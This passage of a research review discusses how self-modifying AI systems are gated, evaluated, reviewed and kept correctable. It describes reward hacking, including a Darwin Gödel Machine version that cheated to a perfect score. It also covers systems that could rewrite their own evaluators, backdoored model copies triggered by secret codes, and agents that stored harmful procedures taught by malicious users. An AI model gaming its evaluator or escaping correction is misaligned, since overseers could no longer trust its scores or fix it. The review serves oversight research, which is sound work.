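| Brief screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| A separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
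| One 5% budget for the run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Rejecting every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The budget prevented every false acceptance, but it improved on screening by less than two points and took 8.9 times as many comparisons. Separate tests did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons, so this experiment gives no evidence that the budget itself helped. When the researchers required more accurate integrals, even screening made no false acceptances, and the stricter gates only added comparisons.

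Another simulation, in which real improvements were small, showed that a strict gate can miss many of them. With the budget, 0.15% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.95% with separate tests. But the system accepted only 0.32 real improvements per run, compared with 1.30 with separate tests. Nearly all the false acceptances that the budget prevented were of changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones.

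The system misses improvements because each attempt gets a smaller share of the budget. By the tenth attempt, the share is 0.045%. The test then detects the larger gain in this simulation only 4.6% of the time, compared with 28.7% at the 5% level. Even the best possible test with the same 512 observations would detect it only 14.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence available to each attempt is limited in a certain way, a system with such a budget will eventually stop accepting changes, though this may take an extremely long time.

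*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds a different ceiling. Its gate approves a change only if the gains on failed tasks exceed the measurement error plus the largest loss it allows on tasks the agent already solves. As the agent improves, the remaining possible gains become too small to pass. Suppose the gate allows an average change of 2 percentage points on solved tasks, and the measurement errors add up to 5 points. If s is the share of tasks the agent solves, the gate can approve further changes only while s < 1 − 0.02s − 0.05, or up to about 93%. More precise evaluation raises this ceiling, as does measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest allowed loss.

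### What a certificate covers

Wu and colleagues also ran their full procedure on an image classifier, in which the system had to choose a new step size. The first candidate reduced it from 0.1 to 0.01. In 25,000 random draws from a set of confirmation images, only the new model was right 3,941 times and only the old model was right 954 times, so the gate accepted the change. On a final set of images, the change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had scored 0.43 points higher in development, but on the confirmation draws it alone was right 401 times, against 405 for the model it would replace, so the gate rejected it.

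Each confirmation took about half a minute, compared with roughly four hours for all the training, because it certified a particular trained model. To certify that the new step size is a better way to learn, the researchers would have to repeat the training many times with each step size, since each training run would count as only one observation. Certificates therefore take much more computing time for changes to how a system learns, which are the changes that matter most for self-configuration.

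In a 2026 revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues also stopped counting gains on a different image task and a simulated lunar lander as certified, because the plotted statistical bounds didn't support them.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tried a similar gate on an agent that repairs software. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system, so Sengupta left it out of the main experiments. In a separate run with the gate on, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent kept its original configuration. The agent still solved 36 of 52 tasks, compared with 29 in a control run with the same configuration. Sengupta attributes the 7-task difference to chance, but it is larger than the 5-task gain reported for the full system over the same control. Because each was run only once, the reported gain is weak evidence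 of an improvement. Sengupta also does not prove that the system's guarantees still hold in combination when the agent generates its own data.

### An evaluator that the system can't edit

All these gates depend on the system being unable to change its own tests. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness that the agent edits. Its safeguards include isolated environments, a check that blocks edits to anything but the harness, and a scan of evaluation runs for reward hacking. Such protection prevents the simplest form of gaming, in which a system rewrites its score.

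Other forms of reward hacking remain possible. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by cheating even though it couldn't see the scoring code. Statistical gates don't help with this, because a trick that adds ten points every time isn't luck and would easily pass any of these tests.

A fixed evaluator also works poorly for a system whose goals change. If the delivery robot's owners decide that only intact parcels should count, an evaluator that still counts every parcel will keep approving changes that make the robot hurry. Wu and colleagues' framework requires new evidence for a new goal, since a certificate for the old goal doesn't cover it. People would then need to write a reliable evaluator for every goal, which would bring back much of the handcrafting that self-configuration was meant to remove.

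One compromise is to let the system change its evaluator under strict conditions. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows this only when the local evaluator's results differ from those of a real-world one, and treats such edits differently from edits to the agent's guidance. The system can edit only components on an approved list. According to the paper, these limits can block useful changes.

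Sengupta's agent writes its own tests for each software fault, using only the description of the fault. A test counts only if the unrepaired code fails it, which rules out tests that any code would pass. The finished repair is then checked against official tests that the agent never sees. People don't have to write the tests that guide each repair, but a wrong repair can still pass the agent's tests. The method is harder to use outside programming, where there may be no faulty version to test against.

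### Whether people can keep up

Logging and limiting edits can make changes easier to understand. *SafeEvolve* (2026) changes one component at a time and tests the old and new versions on the same tasks. It stores each accepted edit with the evidence for it and the information needed to undo it. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that a single update in other systems may change several components, and that treating the update as one unit hides which lasting changes affect safety.

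Edits that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. For example, one edit might make an agent save customers' messages to help with debugging, and another might publish its debugging files so that colleagues can read them. Each could pass review alone, but together they would expose private messages. Reviewers therefore have to consider what each edit does in the current system.

Rollback depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. Cai and colleagues describe MOSS, a system that rewrites the source code of agents in everyday use. It requires the user's approval for each update and restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks. These checks would probably catch a crash but could easily miss a failure like that of the customer-service agent that began granting unreasonable refunds. OpenAI's halt system has the same limitation.

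There is little direct evidence that people can review changes as fast as these systems make them. AIDE² produced 99 rewrites in eight days, or about 12 a day. If a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing them all would take about six hours a day. Reviewing only the seven accepted rewrites would take three and a half hours in total. A strict gate makes human review much more practical, and PACE's reduction from 13–21 accepted edits per run to fewer than one would have the same benefit.

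Reading every change doesn't guarantee understanding. AIDE²'s developers had a complete record and still couldn't identify which rewrites had reduced reward hacking. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists regression tests, gradual deployment, rollback rules and causal evidence for edits as work still to be done. Researchers could test human oversight directly by planting harmful edits among ordinary ones and measuring how many the reviewers find when changes arrive at the system's normal pace.

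### Reading what changed

Reviewers can't read a learned update rule the way they read code, but researchers have worked out how some small ones function. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network as an optimiser for each of four small tasks, the largest of which was training a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters. Each learned optimiser beat well-tuned standard ones on its own task.

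To find out how an optimiser worked, the researchers held its internal state fixed, gave it a range of gradients and plotted the parameter change each one produced. Ordinary gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope depends on the step size. The learned optimisers' lines flattened for large gradients, a form of gradient clipping, which is a standard way to prevent very large updates. The lines also moved up or down as the internal state changed, which is the effect of momentum, where part of earlier updates carries into later ones. Changes in slope showed that the optimisers were adjusting their step sizes.

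The researchers then looked at states in which the network's activity settles. Near such a state, the network follows almost the same equation as momentum, in which a stored value h becomes βh + g when the gradient is g. With β = 0.9, a gradient of 1 adds 1 to the stored value, of which 0.9 remains after one more step and 0.81 after two. In some learned optimisers, the β recovered from the network exactly matched the best hand-tuned value.

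This is good evidence that learned rules can be understood. However, these optimisers took only the gradient as input, and most of the mechanisms already had names, so the researchers knew what to look for. Larger rules such as Disco103 take many more inputs and may use mechanisms that nobody has described.

Changes to a language model's weights are harder to read. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of altered copies of a model, each with a known change. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any altered copy with the adapter attached would correctly describe its own change.

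In the main test, each copy had learned to mention a secret topic, such as basketball, but only when a message began with a particular code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. Its answers scored 4.76 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well they matched the secret topic, compared with 1.21 for asking the copies directly and 1.38 for asking them 20 ordinary questions. The adapter also worked when an invisible character rather than a code triggered the behaviour.

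These results are impressive because ordinary questioning would have missed the changes almost completely. But an adapter trained to report secret topics was useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa. A self-configuring system could make kinds of change that nobody had prepared examples for. The altered model also produces the description itself, so a change that interfered with the adapter could make the description wrong.

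### Remaining open to correction

In their June 2026 paper on teachability, Wang and colleagues argue that people should judge a self-modifying system by whether they can still correct it, as well as by how it behaves now. Tests of behaviour apply only to the current version, so passing them doesn't prove that people could repair a fault they discover later.

The reasoning is sound, but its importance depends on how often self-modification makes systems harder to correct, and the evidence on that is weak. The toy experiment showed only a small effect, and the researchers trained the classifier for longer rather than letting it modify its own learning procedure. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a self-modifying system would choose changes that make it harder to correct.

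Shao and colleagues found that safety training barely helped one self-trained model, which is a more realistic hint that self-training may make models harder to correct. But they didn't give the original model the same safety training, so the result doesn't show that self-training was the cause.

Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that strict limits on what a system may do are safer than relying on its ability to learn. They argue that such limits can block known dangers but don't help a system adapt when the rules change. They also respond to the objection that continued training already keeps a system correctable, arguing that a system can appear to update while treating each correction as an isolated exception. Both replies are reasonable. Wang and colleagues accept that reserving capacity for future corrections may reduce performance, but they don't measure by how much.

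A more serious problem is that a system which is easy to correct may also readily accept harmful changes. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, agents saved harmful procedures that malicious users had taught them. Openness to correction is therefore valuable only if people can control who makes the corrections.

People can only measure correctability by correcting a system and observing how it behaves afterwards, so it is better to treat this as an additional behavioural test, even though the paper's title describes safety as "an epistemic property, not a behavioral one". Researchers could copy a system before and after a period of self-modification, give both copies the same corrections, and test them on related cases that weren't among the corrections. If 100 corrections raise the earlier copy's score from 60% to 80% but the modified copy's only from 60% to 68%, correction has lost 60% of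 its effect. This test matters most for systems that change their weights or their acceptance gates, because people can usually restore the old files if an agent changes only its harness.

### Measurements for a credible assessment

Wang and colleagues propose that developers publish a section on "Assessed Correctability", with the results of correction tests and a statement of whether the system can edit its own gate. A credible assessment would also report measurements that can detect the other failures:

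| Measurement | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| How many changes the system proposed, tested and accepted, including failed attempts | Useless changes that passed because the system tried so many |
| Held-out scores over repeated runs, compared with the original system on the same budget | Overfitting, luck, and gains that come only from extra computation |
| How many previously solved tasks the accepted changes broke | Losses hidden by a higher average |
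| How many planted improvements and planted useless changes the gate accepts | A gate that blocks progress or lets luck through |
| How well the evaluator's scores agree with an independent measure of the goal | Reward hacking |
| Harmful requests carried out and harmless requests refused, before and after self-modification | Loss of safety, or excessive caution |
| How much the same corrections improve the original and modified systems on new cases | Loss of correctability |
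| How many planted harmful edits reviewers find at the system's normal pace, and how long it takes to undo them | Human oversight that can't keep up |
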